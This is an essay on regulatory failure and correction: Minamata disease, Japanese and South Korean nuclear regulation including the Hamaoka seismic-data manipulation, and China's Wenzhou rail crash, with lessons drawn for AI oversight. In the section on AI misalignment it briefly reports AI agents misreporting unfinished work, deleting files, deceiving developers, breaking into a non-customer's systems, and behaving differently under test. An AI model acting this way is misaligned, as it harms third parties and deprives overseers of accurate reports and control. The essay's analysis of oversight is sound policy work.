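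That same December, MITI adopted a plan to move the chemical industry from coal to oil. The plan included a new way of making acetaldehyde from ethylene without the old mercury process. The oil-based method supplied 40 per cent of Japan's acetaldehyde in 1964, 70 per cent in 1965 and all of it by 1969. Nagai attributes the change to cheaper raw materials and to the industry's need for products that used up ethylene. Yahagi argues in *Chisso's Changeover to Petrochemicals and Minamata Disease* (2001) that the disease could have influenced Chisso's plans only in the second half of 1959, when its executives would not admit that the factory was responsible.

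Chisso's new petrochemical plant was making acetaldehyde by 1964, but the old process at Minamata ran for about four more years. State direction thus helped protect a dangerous process and later helped replace it for economic reasons. The ministry was able to speed up the adoption of new technology, and it might have done so sooner if it had taken the poisoning into account.

Japan's environment ministry cites a 1991 comparison that put the damage around Minamata Bay at 12.6 billion yen a year, counting compensation, dredging and lost fishing. Chisso's spending on pollution control averaged 123 million yen a year, about a hundredth as much. The comparison uses what Chisso actually spent and leaves out any lost production, so it doesn't show exactly what prevention would have cost in 1959. Even so, the gap is wide enough that economic growth was a poor excuse for failing to prevent the pollution.

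MITI was only one cause of the delay. The health ministry had refused to support a fish ban before the arguments of 1959, and Kumamoto Prefecture could have imposed one on its own. Many local people also had reasons to protect Chisso, which provided much of Minamata's employment and half its local taxes. The man who had developed the company's acetaldehyde process was the city's mayor for much of the 1950s and 1960s.

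### What forced a correction

In 1965, doctors found Minamata disease far from Minamata, along the Agano River in Niigata. The chemical company Showa Denko made acetaldehyde upstream. The new cases contradicted MITI and Chisso's argument that the acetaldehyde process could not be to blame because nobody was ill near similar plants. The National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Reports by the Social Scientific Study Group on Minamata Disease* later counted the Niigata outbreak among the results of the government's delay. A former official, Michio Hashimoto, chaired the study group.

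The Niigata victims were in a better position to fight than those in Minamata. *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* explains that most lived well downstream of the factory and did not depend on it for work. They sued Showa Denko in 1967, which encouraged a group in Minamata to sue Chisso in 1969. According to *Rediscovery of the Minamata disease in Niigata*, published by the United Nations University, the Niigata lawyers had to learn chemistry from school textbooks and did not expect to win.

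People inside Chisso supplied some of the best evidence. One of its unions declared in 1968 that its own earlier treatment of the victims had been shameful, and its members saved company records that managers were trying to destroy. A photographer had already copied notes on the secret cat experiments while a company doctor was out of the room. Hosokawa confirmed the experiments to the court from his hospital bed in 1970, shortly before he died. The courts ruled for the Niigata victims in 1971 and the Minamata victims in 1973.

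Journalists and writers helped turn a local dispute into a national one, although newspapers had earlier covered the rival theories enthusiastically. Michiko Ishimure's book about the victims, *Kukai jodo*, was widely read. In December 1971, victims began a protest at Chisso's headquarters in Tokyo, where few people relied on the company for a living. They stayed for 18 months, first inside the building and then in the street.

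Some local governments acted before the national one. In 1964, residents and councils around Mishima and Numazu stopped a petrochemical complex that the national government supported, before it caused any pollution. That year Yokohama negotiated its own pollution limits with a power company, and in 1969 Tokyo adopted rules stricter than national law. Voters could reward mayors for cleaner air even when MITI's officials had no reason to care about it. These places also depended less on one employer than Minamata.

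Parliament passed a basic pollution law in 1967 that required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development. In 1970, after disputes over smog and cadmium as well as mercury, parliament removed that condition and passed or revised 14 pollution laws in one session. The Environment Agency opened in July 1971, outside MITI. Within weeks it told the committees assessing patients to presume mercury was responsible when a patient had eaten contaminated fish and had typical symptoms, even if other causes were possible. This fits Johnson's observation that a state organised around growth may respond late to other damage and then act quickly.

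### Seventy years of compensation

The speed didn't last. After claims rose, the agency introduced much stricter criteria in 1977, requiring a combination of symptoms. A year later, Kumamoto Prefecture began borrowing money to help Chisso pay its victims. The prefecture also decided who qualified as a victim, so each person it recognised increased the compensation owed by a company it was supporting financially. It had this conflict of interest even though the regulator had been separated from MITI.

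| Start | Arrangement | Main payment | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Chisso's "sympathy money" | ¥300,000 for a death; ¥100,000 a year for an adult and ¥30,000 for a child | 89 recognised by 1969, not counting those affected before birth |
| 1973 | Agreement after the court ruling | ¥16–18 million, with medical costs and a pension | Officially certified patients |
| 1995 | Political settlement | ¥2.6 million | About 11,000 |
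| 2009 | Special relief law | ¥2.1 million or help with medical costs | About 38,000 |

The National Institute for Minamata Disease counted 3,000 certified patients by the end of 2024, including those in Niigata, and 304 of the 3,000 were still alive. That number understates the harm. The European Environment Agency cites a study that found that the authorities had certified, by 1992, only about a third of 944 people who met even the strict 1977 criteria.

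In 2004, the Supreme Court made the national government and Kumamoto Prefecture jointly liable for a quarter of the compensation in the case before it. The 2009 relief law excluded nearly 9,700 applicants because of their age or where they had lived, according to Newsday's *Japan's court recognizes more victims of Minamata mercury poisoning*. The law also called for a survey of residents' health, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the first one might begin that year. That same month, the Fukuoka High Court rejected the claims of seven more people (Pressenza, 2026).

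### How much export discipline explains

Firms corrected faults relatively early when customers could notice them and buy elsewhere. They corrected harm to third parties much later, after those people had gained lawyers, allies and political influence. A firm with good quality control could still neglect its waste. Showa Denko was one of the first companies to win the Deming Prize, in 1951, and fourteen years later doctors found mercury poisoning downstream of its plant.

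Two kinds of case from two countries cannot prove a general law. The comparison is also imperfect because a bad gearbox is easier to understand than an unfamiliar disease, which explains some of the difference in speed. But it explains little of the delay after 1959, and almost none after 1962. MITI's intervention made the delay in Japan worse, but mercury poisoning does not require a developmental state. A private chemical plant in Dryden, Canada, discharged mercury into a river system from 1962 to 1970 and contaminated the fish that Indigenous communities ate.

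Buyers can sometimes punish a company for harming others. In 1991, a factory in the South Korean city of Gumi leaked phenol, a toxic chemical, into a river that supplied drinking water. Consumers responded by boycotting beer made by the factory's owner, the Doosan group. Chisso sold chemicals to other manufacturers, so the public had no such way to punish it.

Foreign law can also give exporters a reason to reduce an external harm. When the United States passed strict limits on car exhaust in 1970, Honda developed an engine to meet them and sold it there from the 1975 model year. Individual drivers gained little from cleaner exhaust, but Honda could not sell cars in the United States without meeting the standard. Export discipline corrected an external harm in this case because the importing country's regulators checked for it.

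### Which kind of fault is AI misalignment?

Much misalignment resembles poor product quality. If an AI agent deletes files it was told to keep, or reports that it has finished work it hasn't done, the customer suffers first and can switch suppliers more easily than a driver can replace a car. Developers also use their own models, and a model that deceives them may spoil their research, whereas the methylmercury Chisso discharged never spoiled the octanol it sold. Large buyers could demand a warranty like Hyundai's, under which the developer pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

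Other misalignment is more like the mercury poisoning because it can harm people who aren't customers. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not the customer. A developer may also fix the faults that users complain about while leaving a more dangerous one in place, just as Chisso's treatment plant calmed local people without removing the methylmercury. Customers would then see an improvement and have no reason to ask for more.

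AI models are also harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a worn cutting tool makes the same shafts whether or not anyone is measuring them. Stable measurements could therefore give false confidence. Developers might also respond to a warning as MITI did in 1959, by asking for a full explanation of the mechanism before accepting that there is a problem. The decision on the fish suggests a better standard of proof, which is whether the evidence is good enough to justify a precaution.

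The victims of a misaligned model might, however, be heard sooner than the fishermen of Minamata were, because they could include banks, hospitals and technology companies with their own engineers and lawyers. But the people of Minamata were neighbours with the same unusual illness, which doctors could trace to one bay. Harm from AI could be scattered across many countries, with no obvious common cause. It might also be too severe to leave time for a second outbreak and another round of lawsuits.

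When customers cannot see misalignment, export discipline will therefore help only if someone tests for it independently and the results affect sales. South Korean and Japanese officials who hope safety will make their AI easier to export are relying on buyers, or the buyers' governments, to ask for those results.

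## Promotion and regulation in one ministry: nuclear power in Japan and South Korea

Customers can't detect the most serious faults in nuclear power, because a reactor that would fail in a great earthquake supplies the same electricity as one that would survive. Until 2012, the inspectors who looked for those faults in Japan worked for the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a plain case of promoter-regulator conflict. Japan then moved them out of the ministry, a year after South Korea had made a similar change, so the two countries offer some evidence of the effects of separating regulation from promotion.

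### A regulator inside METI

In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura put too much enriched uranium into a tank and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. The accident discredited the Science and Technology Agency, which had licensed the plant. When Japan reorganised its ministries in January 2001, it gave most nuclear safety work to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had long both promoted and regulated commercial reactors, became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA belonged to the part of METI responsible for expanding nuclear power.

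A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's reviews, but it had few staff and could not give orders to power companies. In 2007, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that NISA was effectively independent of METI's energy officials and suggested that Japanese law make this clearer.

NISA was part of METI, which moved its officials to new posts every two or three years, so someone might promote nuclear power, regulate it for a while and then go back to promoting it. Such an official had little time to learn about reactors and good reason not to annoy future colleagues. Some officials also took jobs with power companies when they retired, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". METI counted 68 former officials who had done so over fifty years. One of them, Toru Ishida, headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010 and became an adviser to the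 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in January 2011.

NISA also depended on the companies for technical knowledge, since they employed the specialists and did the calculations that NISA reviewed. At times it treated the companies as allies in promoting nuclear power. According to Chubu Electric, NISA asked the company in 2007 to have local people ask favourable questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant. Chubu declined the request.

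### The inspection records of 2002

Kei Sugaoka, an American who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric, wrote to the ministry in 2000 to say that TEPCO had concealed damage. The ministry gave the company his name and left it to investigate itself. TEPCO denied the allegations, and the inquiry made little progress until General Electric began to cooperate.

In August 2002, NISA announced 29 suspected cases of false inspection records at three TEPCO plants, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Investigators later found that TEPCO had secretly pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel in 1991 and 1992 to pass a leak test. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

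The rules had given TEPCO a reason to conceal the cracks. They required equipment in use to meet the standard for new equipment and provided no method for deciding whether a small crack was harmless. An engineer who reported one might cause a long and unnecessary shutdown. The government introduced a method for assessing cracks and gave NISA a technical support organisation. The governor of Fukushima, Eisaku Sato, also wanted the government to take NISA out of METI, but it did not.

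### The tsunami estimates

The greater danger to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant came from the sea. The company had designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest level measured locally after a Chilean earthquake in 1960. In 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, developed by a committee with many members from the power industry. TEPCO applied it and raised the design height to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea.

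In July 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. The next month, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate how such an earthquake would affect the plant. A TEPCO employee wrote in an email, later used as evidence in court, that he had resisted the request for about 40 minutes, and NISA did not insist.

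In 2008, after NISA had ordered all companies to recheck their plants under new earthquake guidelines, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach as high as 15.7 metres. In June, the company's engineers presented this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and estimated that a sea wall might take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. In July, Muto decided to postpone any construction and ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter further. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, learned of the estimate and let that decision stand.

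TEPCO later described the work as a trial calculation based on severe assumptions. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman said the company had lacked a reasonable model of where such a wave would start, because no similar tsunami was known off Fukushima. It had instead used the source of an 1896 tsunami from farther north. The scientific uncertainty was real, but TEPCO could have made the emergency generators watertight while experts studied it.

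A second warning came from the Jogan tsunami of 869. At a NISA panel in June 2009, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's safety review had ignored it. The company then told NISA that a similar tsunami might reach about 9 metres at the plant, well above the design height but just below the level of the reactors. TEPCO also searched the coast for sand left by the old tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture (TEPCO 2011). NISA did not order any construction.

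TEPCO reported the 2008 estimate to NISA on 7 March 2011, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes. Four days later, a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled its emergency generators and cooling pumps, and three reactors melted down. World Nuclear News reported in *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* that TEPCO first estimated the wave at 7 metres or more, then at 10, and finally at 14.

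NISA therefore had the most alarming estimate for only four days, but it had asked for that estimate in 2002 and had known about the 9-metre estimate for about a year and a half. Courts later disagreed about how much blame this justified. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court found that the state was not liable, because the earthquake was far larger than forecast and a wall designed for the forecast would probably not have stopped the water. One of the four judges dissented, partly because watertight doors could have protected the equipment. The courts also acquitted Muto and Takekuro of criminal negligence.

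### The Diet's inquiry and its critics

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own independent commission on the Fukushima accident, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor. The commission interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "man-made". It found that the nuclear companies had captured their regulators, using their greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules. It also found that both the companies and the regulators had worried that stricter rules would slow reactor operations or help people suing over the reactors.

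In 1993, for example, the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether reactors should be able to survive a long loss of all electrical power. It asked the companies to help write its justification for not requiring this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for a similar emergency. NISA learned about those measures but didn't pass them on. The commission that investigated the Fukushima accident thought it might have been preventable if NISA had done so.

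In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa traced the disaster to "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis replied that blaming culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. A cultural explanation also offers no obvious remedy, whereas a government can change who appoints a regulator.

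Culture can't explain why other Japanese plants did better than Fukushima Daiichi in the same tsunami. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, and all three reactors shut down safely although they were closer to the earthquake. The Tokai plant's owner had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps because Ibaraki Prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate. The wall was unfinished, so the plant lost one of its three emergency generators but kept the other two.

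NISA regulated all these plants, so capture doesn't explain the differences between them either. It better explains why nobody overruled TEPCO after it decided to wait. At Tokai, the prefecture, which had no nuclear programme to promote, applied the pressure that NISA did not.

### South Korea's forged certificates

South Korea's nuclear regulator had been part of the science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research. In October 2011, after Fukushima, the government moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission.

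The new commission soon had reason to distrust the industry. On 9 February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor lost all electrical power for 12 minutes during maintenance. Managers concealed the blackout for a month, until a Busan city councillor overheard people discussing it in a restaurant and began asking questions.

A larger scandal followed in November, after an outsider tipped off Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that ran the country's 23 reactors. Power plants can use ordinary commercial parts such as fuses and switches if a qualified laboratory certifies them. According to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*, eight suppliers had forged about 60 certificates for 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012. The parts went to at least five reactors. Officials said the parts were not critical to safety, but KHNP shut down the two reactors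 that had the most, Yonggwang 5 and 6, to replace them.

The parts that investigators found in 2013 were more dangerous. They were control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident and so must keep working under extreme conditions. Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013) reports that an anonymous tip to the regulator led to the discovery. A company hired to test the cables had invented results for cables that had failed.

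In May the commission stopped two reactors and delayed the start of two more. *S. Korea halts two more reactors over faulty parts* (Park, 2013) reported that this left 10 of the country's 23 reactors offline shortly before summer, and that ministers warned of unprecedented power shortages. Investigators later found forged cable certificates at two further reactors under construction. The commission was evidently willing to use its authority against a state-owned company, even when doing so risked power shortages.

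But it had relied on certificates from laboratories that suppliers paid, and it had no routine way to detect false ones. A wider check of eight reactors, five under construction, covered 218,000 documents. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports that 2,010 of these, nearly 1 per cent, were false. Prosecutors charged about 100 people, including a former head of KHNP.

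The government extended the commission's inspections to suppliers and testing laboratories, required companies to report defective parts, and created an ombudsman to receive tips. It also restricted suppliers' hiring of retired nuclear officials. These changes dealt with the weakness that the scandal had exposed, but a later government audit found the same weakness elsewhere. Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants* reports that the industry ministry blamed six state-approved testing bodies, which had skipped required repeat tests and made up the results.

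Separating the regulator did not cause these failures, since most of the forgeries predated the commission, but it did not prevent or uncover them either. The conflict of interest had moved down to laboratories whose customers wanted passing results.

### Japan's new regulator

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The prime minister appoints the five commissioners who run it, with the Diet's consent. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, but the minister can't direct its safety decisions. Staff who come from a ministry that promotes nuclear power are not supposed to return there. In 2014 the NRA absorbed NISA's old technical support organisation, which gave it more engineers of its own.

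The NRA can apply new safety standards to old reactors, which NISA could not do. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* adds that NRA inspectors can enter a company's headquarters as well as its plants, and that a company faces penalties if it refuses. Under the stricter standards of 2013, every reactor had to pass a new review before it could restart.

By September 2026, 15 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted and 17 more were in the restart process, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA kept TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from 2021 to 2023 because of poor security. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because the owner couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

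Power companies and many members of the governing party complain that the NRA is now too strict, or at least too slow. Officials expected a review to take about two years at most, but the review of Tomari 3 in Hokkaido took twelve. Delay is also harmful, because Japan burned more imported gas and coal while its reactors were idle, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less and caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014.

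That estimate is a serious argument against closing every reactor at once, but a weaker one against the NRA, because public opposition and local governments also kept reactors closed, and courts have halted some that the NRA had approved. Applicants were also to blame for some of the delay. The owner of Tsuruga 2 rewrote geological records in the documents it submitted, which held up the review for years.

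Other critics think the NRA is becoming too close to METI again. In 2022, NRA officials held several unannounced meetings with METI staff who were planning to let reactors run beyond 60 years. The NRA's commissioners approved the change in 2023 by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it and said it did not make anything safer. Responsibility for the limit on reactors' lifetimes passed to METI, but the NRA still decides whether an ageing reactor is safe.

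### Seismic data at Hamaoka

The hardest test of the new arrangement was the Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu Electric had closed the plant in 2011 at the government's request, and applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. A lower estimate would mean less reinforcement and an earlier restart.

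Engineers simulate many possible patterns of shaking, or seismic waves, because small differences in how a fault breaks produce different results. In 2019, Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves and used the one closest to their average. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, Chubu had earlier made several sets of 20 and submitted whichever set it preferred. Later, its staff chose a wave first and then picked 19 others that would make the chosen one look average.

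The second trick can lower the peak much more than the first. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that simulated waves, before any selection, have an average peak of 1,300 gal, a unit of acceleration, and a standard deviation of 150 gal. The average of 20 waves then has a standard deviation of 150/√20, or about 34 gal, so choosing the lowest of ten sets would typically reduce the average by only about 50 gal. But someone who picks the wave first can start with one of 1,050 gal and fill the set with similar ones, if there are enough simulations to choose from. A reviewer who sees only those 20 waves would have little chance of noticing.

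The NRA didn't notice, and in September 2023 it accepted Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. Chubu staff had raised concerns internally in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them.

In February 2025, a whistleblower used the NRA's legally protected reporting channel. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the NRA questioned Chubu repeatedly from May but did not announce the case, partly to protect its source. Chubu admitted the misconduct to the NRA in December, and the NRA suspended its review. The public learned about the case on 5 January 2026.

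In July, the NRA's staff said that Chubu had kept manipulating data after they began asking questions, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). The company had also overwritten data, and the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up, as reported in Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

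A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that it had found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). There were too few records to judge the other 17. The manipulation had begun by about 2012, before the application. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) says the committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But the committee thought top management might have pushed employees into wrongdoing by making an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanding the team responsible for the slow review.

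Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications, though it intends to apply again. In November it sent an improvement plan to the industry minister, who still supervises power companies, and announced penalties for seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December, Zhang (2026) cited Japanese media reports that NRA staff had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories, in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*. According to those reports, a formal sanction was expected before the end of the year.

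The NRA handled this tip better than the ministry had handled Sugaoka's. It protected the whistleblower and suspended the review within ten months, whereas the ministry revealed Sugaoka's name and took two years to make his allegations public. The NRA also acted while the government of Sanae Takaichi was pressing for faster restarts. But its review had failed to detect years of manipulation. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, demanded a re-examination of past reviews in *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026). This demand seems reasonable, since other companies had the same opportunity to select their data.

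### The American split of 1974

The United States had combined promotion and regulation in one agency long before NISA existed. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and making it safe. At hearings on emergency reactor cooling in 1972 and 1973, critics showed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted its safety rules and that the agency had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

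Many of the AEC's staff did the same work in the new regulator. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter's inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived, and that the regulator concentrated on equipment and licences and neglected how operators behaved. A plant in Ohio had a valve problem like the one at Three Mile Island in 1977, but nobody warned the Three Mile Island operators about it. Both the new law and the accident were needed to change how the agency worked.

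A later government can also weaken a regulator without merging it with another agency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. The order gave the commission some of a promoter's aims, though it remained separate from the Department of Energy. The next month, Trump dismissed one of the commissioners.

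### What a separate regulator can and cannot do

The strongest evidence for separation is that regulators changed how they treated powerful companies. Before separation, NISA dropped its request for a tsunami calculation after 40 minutes of argument. The NRA has since refused a reactor and kept others closed for years, and South Korea's commission shut down reactors during a power shortage. Officials who make such decisions no longer damage their own ministry's main project.

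The accident makes it hard to say how much of the change came from separating the regulator. Fukushima turned the Japanese public against nuclear power and brought stricter laws, so a reformed NISA might also have become tougher. South Korea separated its regulator without a disaster at home, but its officials had watched the one in Japan.

Separation has done less to help regulators find faults:

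| Case | Where the regulator sat | How the regulator learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's inspection records, 2002 | In the promoting ministry | A contractor's former inspector wrote to the ministry |
| Fukushima tsunami estimate, 2011 | In the promoting ministry | TEPCO reported it four days before the tsunami |
| Kori 1 power loss, 2012 | Separate | A city councillor overheard a conversation |
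| South Korean control cables, 2013 | Separate | An anonymous tip |
| Hamaoka seismic data, 2025 | Separate | A whistleblower used the official channel |

Routine inspections found none of these problems. The cases are a biased sample, because faults that inspectors catch early seldom become scandals. Still, they suggest that a safe way to report misconduct and direct access to data and parts each matter about as much as the regulator's place in government. The NRA could have asked Chubu for every simulation it had run and repeated some of them itself, and South Korea's commission could have bought and tested a few cables.

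AI regulators will face a version of the Hamaoka problem wherever a government puts its AI safety institute. A developer can run a safety test many times with different instructions and settings, then report the most reassuring result. An outside tester with access to the model can easily repeat the test, whereas checking how a reactor would withstand an earthquake is much harder. A tester who receives only a summary cannot repeat the test, and is in the same position as the NRA when it approved 1,200 gal.

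## Speed targets and bad news: Chinese high-speed rail and aviation

In Japan and South Korea, nuclear safety officials at least worked for a different organisation from the people who ran the reactors. By contrast, until 2013 China's Ministry of Railways planned the country's high-speed lines, organised their construction, ran the trains and supervised its own safety. China's airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s, but they came to answer to a regulator that took many of its standards from abroad. Both industries became much safer, so they are a useful test of the claim that authoritarian programmes cannot learn from their mistakes.

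### A ministry that supervised itself

The railway ministry ran six campaigns to raise train speeds between 1997 and 2007, according to *Conceiving Chinese Speed* (Xiao, 2024). *Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) describes how Liu Zhijun, who became minister in 2003, took charge of plans for 12,000 km of high-speed line, more than existed in the rest of the world, and had crews working around the clock to open the first route in 2008. That autumn China's leaders, hoping to ward off the global recession, more than doubled spending on high-speed rail and raised the target to 16,000 km by 2020.

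The ministry had its own police, courts and judges, and almost nobody outside it checked its work. It sometimes cut the time for bidding on contracts from five days to 13 hours. *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (Tu and Livingston, 2011) reports that drivers of the first 350 km/h trains got ten days of intensive training, although a German expert wanted them to have two or three months. Officials shortened the construction schedule of the Beijing–Shanghai line by a year so that it could open for the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary in the summer of 2011. When delays and power failures followed, managers warned staff that further delays would affect their bonuses.

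The ministry had warnings about its push for speed. In April 2008 two trains collided on an ordinary line in Shandong province, killing 72 people, and newspapers asked whether the speed campaigns were partly to blame. Zhao Jian, a professor at a Beijing transport university, objected publicly to the pace of high-speed construction. Liu summoned him and advised him to keep quiet, and the president of his university later told him to stop voicing his opinions.

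The Party removed Liu in February 2011, but the reason was corruption. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, soon announced that top speeds would fall from 350 to 300 km/h, largely because people feared that corrupt contracting had made the new lines unsafe. The ministry had begun to correct itself three months before its worst high-speed accident, but had not yet dealt with the equipment that failed.

### The collision near Wenzhou

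A signalling system has to detect which sections of track have trains on them. On the line near Wenzhou, in eastern China, equipment passed an electric current through the rails of each section and could detect a train by the change its wheels made to the current. Engineers design such systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that if equipment breaks, the signal should turn red, so that the fault delays trains instead of causing a collision.

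On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in the signalling equipment, and one signal wrongly showed green. Railway Gazette, summarising the official report, says that a station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed this one. A dispatcher in Shanghai told the driver of train D3115 to keep below 20 km/h if he reached a red signal. The signalling system then stopped the train automatically, and the driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. He called the dispatcher six times without getting through.

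The dispatcher, who was working a 12-hour shift and handling at least ten trains in a violent storm, saw a clear track on his display and allowed the next train, D301, to proceed. When D3115 finally moved, it entered a section where the detection equipment still worked and appeared on the display. Less than a minute later, D301 ran into it at 99 km/h. Carriages fell from a viaduct and 40 people died. Early reports counted 192 injured, while the final official figure was 172.

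The problem was how quickly the signalling equipment had been developed, not the speed of the trains, which was 99 km/h. The state-owned signalling company had produced the equipment in about six months, starting in June 2007. According to Han (2012), the official report found that the company's design institute had set up no formal development team and had not fully tested the equipment, and that the ministry had allowed it to be installed at Wenzhou before sufficient testing. The equipment had nevertheless won first prize in the industry's awards for new technology.

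Staff could still have prevented the crash by stopping the trains until they had repaired the signal. Wang Mengshu, deputy head of the investigating committee, told Osnos that the maintenance workers "didn't dare". Li, Tang and colleagues re-examined the accident in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*. They found that the rules gave the dispatcher and the local station operator overlapping control of the trains, and concluded that the dispatcher had believed the system was fail-safe. Stopping the trains was certain to cause a delay, whereas the equipment was supposed to make a collision impossible.

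### Buried carriages and a public outcry

Within two days, excavators had broken up the carriages, and workers buried some of the wreckage beside the line. Trains were soon running again, although investigators had not finished. Rescuers had called off the search before someone found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage.

Many people assumed that officials were destroying evidence, but an unnamed railway worker told Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) that the crew had pushed debris into a pit because the site was too cramped for heavy rescue equipment. He added that railway staff had also buried wreckage in 2008, though only after investigators had collected their evidence. He may have been right about the motive, but burying a damaged train before anyone has examined it makes it harder to find out why it crashed.

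The Party's propaganda department told editors not to question or elaborate on official accounts. This had limited success, because passengers and witnesses were posting on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Even a presenter on state television asked on air whether people could travel on roads that would not collapse. Officials dug the buried train back up. After talking to the families, the authorities raised their compensation offer for each death from 500,000 to 915,000 yuan.

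The government promised a report by September but published it on 28 December. The report blamed 54 people. Beijing Review (2011) names the three held mainly responsible: Liu, his deputy chief engineer and the former chairman of the signalling company. The report was unusually frank by Chinese standards. It even criticised the ministry for releasing information late, according to Shanghai Daily's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*.

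The report considered whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults but, as Railway Gazette noted, did not say whether investigators had found similar problems elsewhere. That was probably what passengers most needed to know, because the ministry had installed the same type of signal across the country, according to Osnos.

### The railway after the ministry

Soon after the crash, the ministry recalled 54 trains to test their sensors, stopped work on new lines and slowed the fastest services. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry. The sociologist Alvin So notes that its duties went to the transport ministry, a new railway administration and a state company, China Railway Corporation. The ministry's debts and corruption were also reasons to break it up, but the result was close to the professional train safety authority that Dong (2012) had recommended in an MIT thesis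 on the crash.

The new railway administration writes the safety rules and supervises the company. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* describes the company's routine for following them. An empty train checks each line every morning before the first passengers travel, and an inspection train examines the track, signals and overhead wires every ten days. The company closes each line for four hours of maintenance every night.

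The separation is only partial, however. Before a line opens, the company's own regional office tests it and the company's safety department assesses whether it is ready. Formal acceptance, which usually involves the railway administration or the state planning commission, normally comes after the line has carried passengers for about a year. A regulator that mostly sees the company's test results could miss selective reporting, as Japan's nuclear regulator did at Hamaoka.

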